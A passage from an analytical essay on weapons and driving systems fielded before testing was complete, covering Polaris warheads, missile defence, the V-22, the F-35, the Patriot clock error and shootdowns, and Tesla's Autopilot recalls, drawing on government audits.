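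Miller and colleagues also reject the idea that any nuclear weapon can be "thoroughly tested". A typical design went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in development and service combined, far too few for useful statistics. They report that a third of the designs fielded since 1958 needed further nuclear tests afterwards, although experts had considered each one adequately tested when it entered service. These are good reasons to expect surprises and to be wary of adding an unfamiliar part to a warhead when nobody can test the result.

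### Why nobody noticed

Polaris crews never fired a warhead in war, so they could maintain the missile, practise launching it and return from every patrol without learning whether the warhead would explode. Tests of new warheads could not reveal the fault either, because it developed inside the warhead over time.

In the one live test, on 6 May 1962, the submarine USS Ethan Allen fired a Polaris missile across the Pacific and its warhead exploded. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* describes the missile as one from the stockpile of weapons in service. Later accounts add that technicians had modified the warhead before the test, so it may not have been representative of the others. Even an unmodified warhead would have been only about two years old, with less time to corrode than those that engineers sampled later. A single test would also have had a 50% chance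 of succeeding even if half of all the warheads had been duds.

The absence of war also gave false reassurance. Polaris could deter Soviet leaders as long as they thought it would probably work, whether or not its warheads were sound. Americans could therefore learn nothing about the condition of the weapons from the policy's apparent success.

Secrecy kept outsiders from noticing the fault. Miller and colleagues said in 1987 that many of the technical facts in their report had never appeared in an unclassified publication. By then the W47 had been out of service for more than a decade. The fault is not known to have injured anyone, but for part of the 1960s American leaders and the public depended on a deterrent weaker than they had reason to believe.

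## Missile defence and military aircraft built before their tests were finished

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the American system for shooting down long-range missiles. Like Polaris, it has never been used in war. The United States began deploying it in 2004 with much of the planned testing still to be done, on the kind of overlapping schedule that the Air Force had used for Atlas.

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) describes how an interception is meant to work. Infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a launch. Radars track the objects that the missile releases and try to distinguish the warhead from spent motors, debris and decoys, which engineers call discrimination. A rocket then carries a kill vehicle, a small device with its own sensors and thrusters, towards the point where its path and the warhead's should cross. The kill vehicle finds the warhead, steers into it above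 the atmosphere and destroys it by collision alone. They may approach each other at 10 kilometres per second.

### The order to field interceptors by 2004

By August 2000 the program had attempted three interceptions and failed in two. DOT&E concluded that the results supported further development but not deployment, and made 50 recommendations for better testing. President Bill Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor. The schedule at that time called for 16 attempted interceptions by the end of 2004 and three more during the initial operational trials in 2005.

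George W. Bush's administration was in more of a hurry, and in 2002 it withdrew from the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Secretary of Defense that year also gave the Missile Defense Agency nonstandard powers to tailor its own milestones and deploy new technology as soon as it could. In December Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the system by 2004. A night-time test failed the same month because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket.

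GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) listed what remained untested seven months before the Pentagon's September deadline. No component had flown in the configuration the Pentagon was about to deploy.

| Part or condition | State of testing before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Two models of three-stage booster rocket | Neither had flown in an attempted interception |
| Cobra Dane, a critical radar in Alaska | No demonstration planned in a flight test |
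| The whole system working together | No flight demonstration planned |
| Decoys | Certain simple types absent from all flight tests planned until September 2007 |
| New intercept regions over the Pacific | One of five due for a test |
| Severe weather | Computer simulation instead of flights |

The agency was acting on most of the advice about flight tests and building launch sites that would make later tests more realistic. But it had postponed thorough ground trials of the kill vehicle to free money for other priorities.

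The rival in this case was North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. That year a commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, later Bush's defence secretary, warned that such a country could have an ICBM within about five years of deciding to build one. North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, almost thirteen years after the deadline. Nobody in 2002 could have known the wait would be so long, but the agency turned out to have had time to finish the planned trials and spend years on repairs before that flight.

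### A fault found during production

Between the order and the end of 2023, the agency attempted 12 interceptions with GMD and succeeded in seven. In the first two attempts, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor did not launch. Three hits followed between 2006 and 2008, then three misses between January 2010 and July 2013. The attempts in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023 all succeeded, and the one in 2017 was the first against an ICBM-range target. This count leaves out a 2007 test that the agency abandoned because the target failed.

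With seven hits in 12 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from 28 to 85 percent. Even that range assumes that the agency flew the same weapon under the same conditions each time, but it kept changing the design. According to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), DOT&E had reported for more than a decade that it could not quantify the system's effectiveness because there had been too little flight and ground testing.

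Both failures in 2010 involved an upgraded kill vehicle, which the agency had begun to install before one had hit a target. Investigators traced the second failure to a design fault that let vibration in flight disturb the guidance unit. Production was already under way, and GAO reported in 2012 that the discovery had raised costs and delayed deliveries, and that interceptors already in their silos might need a retrofit. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the upgraded interceptor's capability rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. The new kill vehicle first hit a target in June 2014, three and a half years after the second failure.

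GAO warned that concurrency also creates pressure to keep producing, because a pause leaves factories and workers idle.

In 2015 the agency began work on a replacement kill vehicle. The Pentagon's cost-assessment office advised it to develop several designs for the components until tests had confirmed the main one. The agency refused because this would probably have delayed the first deliveries. It also chose some components with known performance risks. The Pentagon cancelled the project in August 2019 because of fundamental design problems. The agency told GAO that it had actively managed the risks until it became clear that the contractor could not overcome them. But it had put its schedule ahead of protection against a bad design, much as it had in 2004.

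### Was a limited defence better than none?

Rumsfeld acknowledged that GMD would be "a very preliminary, modest capability". Defenders of the decision to field it argue that a modest defence was better than none. If North Korea had fired one or two missiles, even an unreliable interceptor might have saved a city. A government may also be less willing to launch a missile if it cannot be sure the missile will get through.

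Commanders can also compensate for poor reliability by firing several interceptors at each warhead. At the 58 percent hit rate of the tests since 2002, two interceptors would have an 83 percent chance of at least one hit, and four would have a 97 percent chance. But this calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently. If all four share a design fault, as the upgraded kill vehicles did in 2010, they may all miss.

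Another argument was that the deployed equipment would also serve as a test range. Some of it did, but in 2004 the agency did not plan to use the Alaskan interceptors or the Cobra Dane radar in intercept tests before late 2007. The system had also cost about $53 billion by 2020. Leaders who overrate a defence may take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.

The defenders' argument therefore justifies fielding a handful of interceptors in 2004, provided that everyone who relied on them knew how little they had been tested. It is a much weaker justification for producing upgraded interceptors before any of them had hit a target.

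The force grew anyway: the Obama administration first capped it at 30 interceptors, then decided in 2013 to expand it to 44, and the agency installed the last of these in November 2017, according to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*. The *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that supports missile defence, still gives the number as 44. It adds that the system was designed to stop missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, not the advanced missiles of Russia or China.

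DOT&E now says GMD has shown it can stop a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures when the full network of sensors supports it, which is an improvement on 2004. However, in the only flight event of fiscal year 2025 in which GMD engaged a target, the interceptor was simulated. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests.

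Collins (2026), the general who directs the agency, told Congress in April that it would now offer tests at least every quarter. He also said that American missile defences had saved thousands of lives during Iran's attacks, crediting Patriot, the Army's THAAD batteries and the Navy's Aegis ships. These systems mainly defend against shorter-range missiles. Their success shows that hitting a missile with a missile can work in war, but is not evidence about the interceptors in Alaska and California. The agency is developing the Next Generation Interceptor as a successor to those.

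### The V-22's missing descent tests

No enemy missile attack has yet shown whether the gaps in GMD's testing matter. Testing of the V-22 Osprey, a Marine Corps transport aircraft, also had a gap, and a fatal accident followed. The V-22 takes off like a helicopter, with its two large rotors facing upwards, then tilts them forward and flies like an aeroplane.

A rotor that descends quickly with little forward speed can sink into the air it has just pushed down. The air then circulates around the blade tips, and the rotor loses much of its lift. Pilots call this vortex ring state. An ordinary helicopter in this state drops. The V-22's rotors sit at opposite ends of its wing, so one may lose lift before the other and the aircraft can roll over.

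The developers had planned to test 103 combinations of speed, weight, rate of descent and other conditions relevant to this hazard, but they flew 33. GAO reported in 2001 that the program had cut the tests to meet its cost and schedule targets. On 8 April 2000, during the operational trials, a V-22 on a night exercise in Arizona descended too fast behind another aircraft, rolled over and crashed. All 19 Marines on board died, 15 of them passengers.

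The crew had been descending at more than twice the permitted rate, so the missing tests were not the only cause. But a pilot treats a limit differently if he knows that exceeding it may flip the aircraft rather than cause a rough landing, and nobody had collected the data that would have shown how serious the danger was.

A hydraulic leak and a software error caused a second V-22 to crash that December, killing four more Marines. The Marine Corps grounded the aircraft until 2002. Test pilots then flew the descents that the program had skipped. They found that vortex ring state set in only well beyond the permitted rate of descent, and that a pilot could escape it by tilting the rotors forward. The fix was largely better training and a cockpit warning, which the program could have had before it put passengers on board.

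The pressure on the V-22 program came from the Marines' ageing helicopters and years of budget fights, including an earlier defence secretary's attempt to cancel it. The aircraft had no foreign competitor, but fear of losing funding can shorten a test plan as much as fear of a foreign rival can.

### The F-35: production before flight

The F-35 stealth fighter is the largest American example of concurrency, the practice of producing a weapon while still testing it. The Pentagon began production in 2006, before the first test flight. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then its acting head of acquisition, called this "acquisition malpractice". He said the planners had expected flight tests to find few problems because they trusted their computer models too much.

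GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, has delivered every production batch with major deviations from the contract's specifications. Of 830 distinct deviations, 475 remained unresolved in March 2025, some after 15 years. Program officials attributed the deviations largely to deliberately overlapping development and production. By the time durability tests and inspections found parts that cracked, corroded or wore out early, many aircraft already contained them.

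Even the figure of 475 understates the remaining retrofit work. The program can close a deviation once Lockheed Martin has corrected the production line and started fixing the aircraft already delivered, though some may still need the fix. The program can also accept a deviation permanently in return for something else, such as a lower price.

The law bars full production before operational testing, but it did little to limit the number of aircraft at risk. The F-35 finished its initial operational tests in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin had built nearly a thousand aircraft under the rules for early production batches.

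### Aircraft delivered without their combat software

In 2023 the F-35 program began building jets with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), an upgrade to the processor, memory and cockpit displays. TR-3 is the basis for Block 4, a later package of weapons, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. The TR-3 software was unstable. Test pilots found that it did not start up reliably, and it caused problems with the radar and displays.

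The American services stopped accepting the new aircraft in July 2023. Lockheed Martin kept building them and stored up to 110, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). Full-rate production was approved during this pause, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

Deliveries resumed in July 2024 with a shortened version of the software. To stabilise it, engineers had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s had. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* reports that by the end of September 2025 the American services had received 158 TR-3 aircraft, nearly a fifth of all their F-35s, and that none was capable of combat.

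The latest public GAO figures on deliveries and upgrades are from September 2025.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay of delivered aircraft | 61 days in 2023 | 238 days in 2024, when all 110 were late |
| First combat-capable TR-3 aircraft | Planned for 2023 | Expected in 2026 |
| Completion of Block 4 | 2026, with 66 capabilities | 2031 at the earliest, with fewer capabilities |
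| Estimated cost of Block 4 | $10.6 billion | $16.5 billion, as of 2021 |

An F-35 counts as delivered when the government accepts it, which moves it off the manufacturer's land and triggers most of the payment. But it cannot fight until its software has been written, tested and installed. In early 2025 deliveries rose rapidly as the stored aircraft left the factory, but this added no combat-ready TR-3 aircraft to the force.

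The government had reasons to accept the F-35s before TR-3 was ready. More than a hundred fighters parked at the contractor's facilities were vulnerable to a single storm or accident, and pilots could use them for training. The government withheld about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed Martin met certain conditions, such as showing that the weapons worked. But that is only around 5 percent of an F-35's price, so the buyer bears most of the cost of waiting. GAO argued that the program had put itself in this position by planning for high production rates when TR-3 was not ready.

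Accepting aircraft before their software is finished can also lower a fleet's readiness figures. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, and the share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent. Air Force officials blamed the 2025 decline partly on new aircraft that lacked working software, along with scarce parts and corrosion.

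Updates for the older aircraft were also late. DOT&E found that one release, planned for March 2023 in three versions, had gone through at least 13 and still had not reached ordinary squadrons by the end of September 2025. In that fiscal year, testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it, many about functions that had worked before. DOT&E attributed these regressions to inadequate testing of each new version. Some faults also go unrecorded. Pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but the maintenance system does not log these restarts automatically, and pilots often fail to mention them afterwards.

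The next F-35s are due to have a new radar, which is also late. The factory cannot simply install the old radar in the meantime, because its mounting is different. The Aviationist reported in March 2026 that new American F-35s would be built from that autumn with ballast in the nose to keep them balanced without a radar. Software cannot replace the missing part, so each aircraft will need a physical retrofit before it can fight as designed.

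The Aviationist also cautions against exaggerating the problem. About 650 American F-35s have the older equipment and can fight, and F-35s flew extensively in the 2026 operations against Venezuela and Iran. That is good evidence that the older design works, though it doesn't show how much maintenance each mission took. Lockheed Martin's promise, however, is about the newer aircraft.

Outsiders will find it harder to check whether the company keeps it. In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of GAO's annual review of F-35 production and modernisation for the first time in over 20 years (South China Morning Post, *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time*, 2026). Britain helps pay for the aircraft's development, but it had not seen the review two months later either, according to Allison (*Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, 2026). In October the Pentagon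 and Lockheed Martin agreed on a framework for at least 850 more F-35s over ten years, subject to approval by Congress (The Insider, *Пентагон не знает, что стало с более чем 1 млн деталей*).

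## The Patriot air defence system in 1991 and 2003

Unlike the interceptors in Alaska, the US Army's mobile Patriot system has faced enemy missiles in several wars, starting with the Gulf War of 1991. Patriot was built to shoot down aircraft, but for that war engineers adapted it to stop ballistic missiles, and they kept rewriting its software while troops were using it.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a computer, and typically eight launchers with four missiles each. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), Patriot's designers meant it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected each battery to move often and run for only a few hours in one place. By 1988, new software also let it track certain Soviet ballistic missiles. A second upgrade, PAC-2, was to add a faster fuse and a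 warhead with larger fragments, so that Patriot could destroy an incoming warhead instead of just knocking it off course.

### Ready in a week

The PAC-2 missile was not ready when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Army had three of them, all in use for tests in New Mexico. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to the Army's history of the war, describes how soldiers disconnected them from the test instruments and shipped them to Saudi Arabia with the word "experimental" still on their sides.

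Iraq's main missile, the Al-Hussein, was a lengthened Soviet Scud and is usually called a Scud too. It flew at 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second, faster than the 5,200 to 5,900 of the Soviet missiles that Patriot could already track. Davis (1992) told Congress in *Operation Desert Storm*, testimony for GAO, that the Army and its contractors had adapted the software to the faster missile in less than a week. Factories then rushed out the new interceptors, and about 600 were in the region by the end of January 1991.

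The Army had a better reason to hurry than the builders of Atlas or GMD, because Iraq already had ballistic missiles. About 80 of them came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 war.

In the first attacks, Scuds often broke apart unexpectedly as they fell because Iraq's changes had weakened them, so five could look like fifteen on a radar screen. The Army changed Patriot's software six times between August and February, partly to reduce false targets and partly to intercept Scuds at a higher altitude. Each change put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. Many crews also switched to manual launch, so that a soldier rather than the computer fired the Patriot missiles.

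### The clock error

Patriot's computer uses a missile's speed and the time of its last radar detection to predict where it will next appear. The computer then processes only the radar echoes from an area around that point, called the range gate. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the missile's echo and loses track of the missile.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But a computer stores numbers in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer could hold only 24 binary digits, so it cut the number short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out the size of the error:

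stored value = 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰)

error per tick = 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The clock ticked 36,000 times an hour, so the error grew by about 0.0034 seconds an hour. The range gate moved by a distance equal to the total error multiplied by the speed of a Scud, about 2,000 metres per second.

| Running time | Ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 0.0034 | 7 m |
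| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 1,728,000 | 0.1648 | 330 m |
| 72 hours | 2,592,000 | 0.2472 | 494 m |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 m |

These results match the errors and distances in every row of GAO's table. But GAO's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the last shift only about 575 metres. The table evidently uses a higher speed, in line with the figures Davis gave Congress. The table also has a small mistake at 100 hours, where the decimals of the computer's time should be .6567, not .6667.

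Skeel noticed that the arithmetic leaves a puzzle. To track a missile, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Over one second, the remaining error would move the gate by about two millimetres.

Skeel learned that one of the wartime updates had added a more accurate way of converting clock time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers had not inserted it in all of them. The computer could therefore subtract an old, inaccurate time t₁ from a new, accurate time t₂:

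calculated interval = t₂ − t₁ × (1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (t₂ − t₁) + 2⁻²⁰ × t₁

The last term is the whole error since the clock started. Skeel doesn't name his informants, and GAO doesn't mention the incomplete update, but his account explains how an old inaccuracy could suddenly matter. If he is right, the fault at Dhahran was a regression, caused by an update that made only part of the program more accurate.

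### Fifteen days from discovery to correction

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. American commanders could have attached portable ones, but they feared that these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours of continuous running.

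| Stage | Dates in 1991 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, counted from the first Scud attacks | 17 January to 11 February | 25 days |
| Writing and releasing the correction | 11 to 16 February | 5 days |
| Delivering it to Dhahran | 16 to 26 February | 10 days |

The date of the incomplete update is not public, so the fault may have been present before the fighting began. Once the Army knew about the fault, its programmers wrote a fix quickly. Delivering the fix took twice as long as writing it because the Army had to arrange wartime air and ground transport to every Patriot site.

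Until the software arrived, crews could have restarted the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. But nobody told them how often to do it. The office believed that Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent in eight hours, which implies a shift of 50 percent in 20 hours, but officials did not make that calculation. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for so long. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was.

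On 25 February Alpha Battery, one of six protecting Dhahran, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew had last restarted it around the day of the warning or earlier. The battery did not fire at an approaching Scud, which hit a warehouse the Army was using as a barracks, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding 97. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

The Army later ran an endurance test to check for other problems caused by long running times. A similar test before the war might have revealed the drift if the faulty update was already in place. But the designers had expected batteries to move every few hours, and the new mission changed how long Patriot ran as well as its targets.

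A working clock might not have saved the soldiers. The fault prevented Alpha Battery from attempting an interception, but experts still disagree about how often such attempts succeeded.

### How many Scuds did Patriot stop?

General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, put Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President George H. W. Bush put it at 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* The Army lowered its official success rate from 96 percent in March 1991 to 69 percent that May and 59 percent in April 1992. Davis testified that the evidence did not support an earlier claim of about 70 percent. In some cases, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

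The display in the control station reported a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near the point where the computer expected the Scud. But according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*, the fuse could go off at up to six times the maximum distance for a likely kill. The Army also counted a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of success. In Saudi Arabia, however, one engineer had investigated only about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters. Some Scuds also failed to explode even though Patriot never engaged them.

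GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a fuller review that September, found strong evidence, such as Patriot fragments inside a Scud, that the target was destroyed in about 9 percent of engagements. The evidence was weaker for another 16 percent. The 9 percent includes only well-documented successes, so the true rate could be higher.

Theodore Postol and George Lewis, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used television footage instead. An interceptor had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a Scud, and the footage often showed it exploding much farther away. They scored 27 to 29 of the roughly 44 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed their method and found it sound, though one of the six reviewers doubted that the bright object in the videos was always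 the warhead. The Army's final figure allowed for only 18 failures in the whole war. Postol and Lewis counted at least 26 failures on film, so the two counts conflict even if every unfilmed attempt succeeded.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999) defended Patriot in *Response to Science & Global Security Article*. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer. The three argued that Postol and Lewis's criteria made it virtually impossible for Patriot to score a success. The evidence for 12 of the 29 supposed failures was mainly flashes on the ground, which a heavy object landing at high speed could cause even if its warhead was disabled. In two other cases the video seemed to show only clear misses, but searchers had found Patriot fragments or fragment holes in the debris.

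These are fair reasons to doubt a success rate of zero, but they do not support the early claims. Stein and colleagues accept eight failures because those Scuds caused extensive damage. Even if the other 36 of the 44 engagements had succeeded, the success rate would have been only about 82 percent. The evidence suggests a much lower rate, though the missing recordings make it impossible to say how low.

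The Army's history also credits Patriot with helping to keep Israel out of the war, since Israel's entry could have split the coalition. As with Polaris, belief in the weapon may have been enough. But the same belief could hinder efforts to improve it. Israeli investigators found that on their first day, batteries had reported hitting missiles that then exploded on the ground. Engineers who trusted such reports would have had no reason to look for a fault.

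Sullivan and colleagues recommended that a weapon's manufacturer and program office should not be the only ones to judge its performance. They also wanted technical staff to accompany new weapons into combat and collect data, because realistic tests are often impossible. Stein and colleagues agreed almost completely with these recommendations. But in 1994 the Pentagon turned down an offer of another independent study, saying it would add little.

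### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Patriot did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements with ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. These missiles were slower than those of 1991 and did not break up in flight. But Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

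The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal to check whether the aircraft was friendly and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

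The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the findings of the air force's inquiry. Programmers had based the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles on many kinds from around the world, and the inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and matched to the threat from Iraq. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

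The battery was also operating autonomously, meaning without a direct link to its headquarters. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two identification signals in use. A working reply from the Tornado to the other signal would have prevented the attack, but the aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power, that the cockpit did not display.

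Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as The Register (2004) reported. This time the system had mistaken an aircraft for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not make. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. With 9,000 enemy missiles and the same number of sorties, crews could reasonably have trusted nearly every alarm.

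A human decision to fire adds little protection if the crew cannot independently check the computer. Breaking Defense (2017) quotes John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as calling an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". The British inquiry considered the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but largely for a different kind of war.

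*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents involving software, attributes the shootdowns largely to poor contact between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote Patriot's software. That explanation fits the overly broad missile criteria but not the missing radio equipment or the Tornado's silent transponder, which better software alone would not have corrected.

Haste was not the main cause either, since Patriot had been in service for 18 years. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix the problem permanently. It recommended finding and fixing the fault, setting aside safe return routes for aircraft, and giving Patriot crews more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

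## Driver assistance and driverless cars corrected by remote update

In 1991 the US Army took ten days to deliver corrected software for the Patriot missile system to Dhahran, whereas Tesla can begin sending a correction to its customers' cars on the day it files the paperwork. With corrections this quick to deliver, Tesla has sold two driving systems while still developing them.

Tesla released Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane, in October 2015 and labelled it a beta, meaning a version that users try before it is finished. Autopilot combines Autosteer with a cruise control that matches the speed of the traffic ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta extended automatic steering to city streets. Tesla gave it to a small group of customers in October 2020 and opened it in November 2022 to everyone in North America who had bought the FSD option.

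Neither system made the car driverless. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the driver must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, watch the road and intervene whenever necessary. Tesla designed Autosteer for highways without cross traffic, but drivers could also switch it on elsewhere. Customers were in effect doing the work of professional test drivers without the training or the freedom from other tasks, and they had usually bought the system to make driving less work.

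Customers' cars also record video and driving data that Tesla uses to train the next version. Tesla can collect clips of moments that interest its engineers, such as a driver suddenly taking over. Staff or software label what each clip shows, engineers retrain the system on the enlarged collection, and Tesla sends the new version to the cars. A large fleet encounters far more rare events than a few hundred test cars could. But the method works best for faults that leave a trace in the data, and if the driver also fails to notice a hazard, there is no takeover to flag the system's error.

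### Competition and crash statistics

Tesla's car sales have been falling, and the company wants investors to see its future in self-driving software, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Elon Musk, its chief executive, has promised to turn millions of customers' cars into taxis. Tesla's main rivals in that business are Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an audit of how Tesla had certified them, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

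Commercial pressure may have affected the design of Tesla's Autopilot. Missy Cummings, a robotics expert who testified against Tesla in 2025, said that other carmakers had restricted their systems to suitable roads by 2019. She called Tesla's decision not to do so "a way to sell more cars", according to News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026).

Tesla defends its approach by claiming that its technology is safer than a human driver. If that is true, waiting for a finished product would lead to more deaths. The company supports this claim by publishing how many miles its cars travel per crash with and without Autopilot, but the comparison is unfair.

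Drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that drivers have one crash per million miles on highways and four in cities, and that Autopilot changes neither rate. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles but only 50 percent of other miles are on highways, the averages are 1.3 crashes per million miles with Autopilot and 2.5 without. Autopilot would seem to prevent almost half of all crashes even though it had no effect. Comparing Teslas with the average American car adds other differences, because Teslas are newer than average, have automatic emergency brakes and belong to people who can afford them.

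Tesla also receives no data on many crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that in most cases the company gets crash data only if an airbag or similar device fires and the car still has a working antenna and a mobile signal. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States. A company that compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would look more than five times safer than it was.

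Tesla's critics can make the same kind of mistake. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculated that Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the crashes carmakers have reported to NHTSA under its driver-assistance rules, nearly 4,000 in total. He concedes that Teslas probably also cover the most miles with such systems. Most other makers rely on customers to tell them about a crash, so they hear of fewer. Early crash counts for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have a similar problem. Elektroniktidningen's *Tesla får miljardböter för dödsolycka under självkörning* reports 14 crashes, or one per 92,000 kilometres, and calls this several times the human rate. But a robotaxi company must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't.

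A fair test of Autopilot would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads. Tesla has made that hard for outsiders by blacking out the description of events in 99.9 percent of its crash reports. Lambert found that General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none. So outsiders can't tell from the public figures whether Autopilot makes driving safer or more dangerous.

### The recalls of 2023

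In American law, a recall is a formal admission that a product has a safety defect, together with a free remedy. When the remedy is a remote software update, the owner of a recalled car may not have to take it anywhere.

On 25 January 2023 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall FSD Beta because of four faults. The software could drive through a junction on a yellow light that was about to turn red, stop too briefly at stop signs, respond poorly to changing speed limits, and go straight on from a turn-only lane. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company disagreed with the regulator's analysis but decided on 7 February to recall all 362,758 cars that had the software or were about to receive it. It knew of no injuries or deaths from these faults, and promised an update within weeks. Tesla wrote that the danger could arise before "some drivers may intervene", so its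 safety design depended partly on customers paying attention.

The Autopilot recall that December concerned whether customers were paying attention to the road. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas on Autopilot encountered fire engines, police cars and other emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier accidents. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of those were fatal.

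For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In a slightly larger group of 135 crashes, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Fortune (2022) reported NHTSA's finding that drivers often had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, and still failed to act. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than a second before the crash. Tesla mainly checked for hands on the wheel, which is much easier to measure than attention.

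NHTSA also tested other makers' systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot worked in a wide range of conditions but did little to keep drivers involved. If a driver corrected the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, while the other systems let the driver steer and then resumed. The regulator also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

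Tesla disagreed with this analysis as well, but on 12 December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads. The investigation had taken 28 months. Tesla expected to start sending the update immediately.

### Twenty crashes after the remedy

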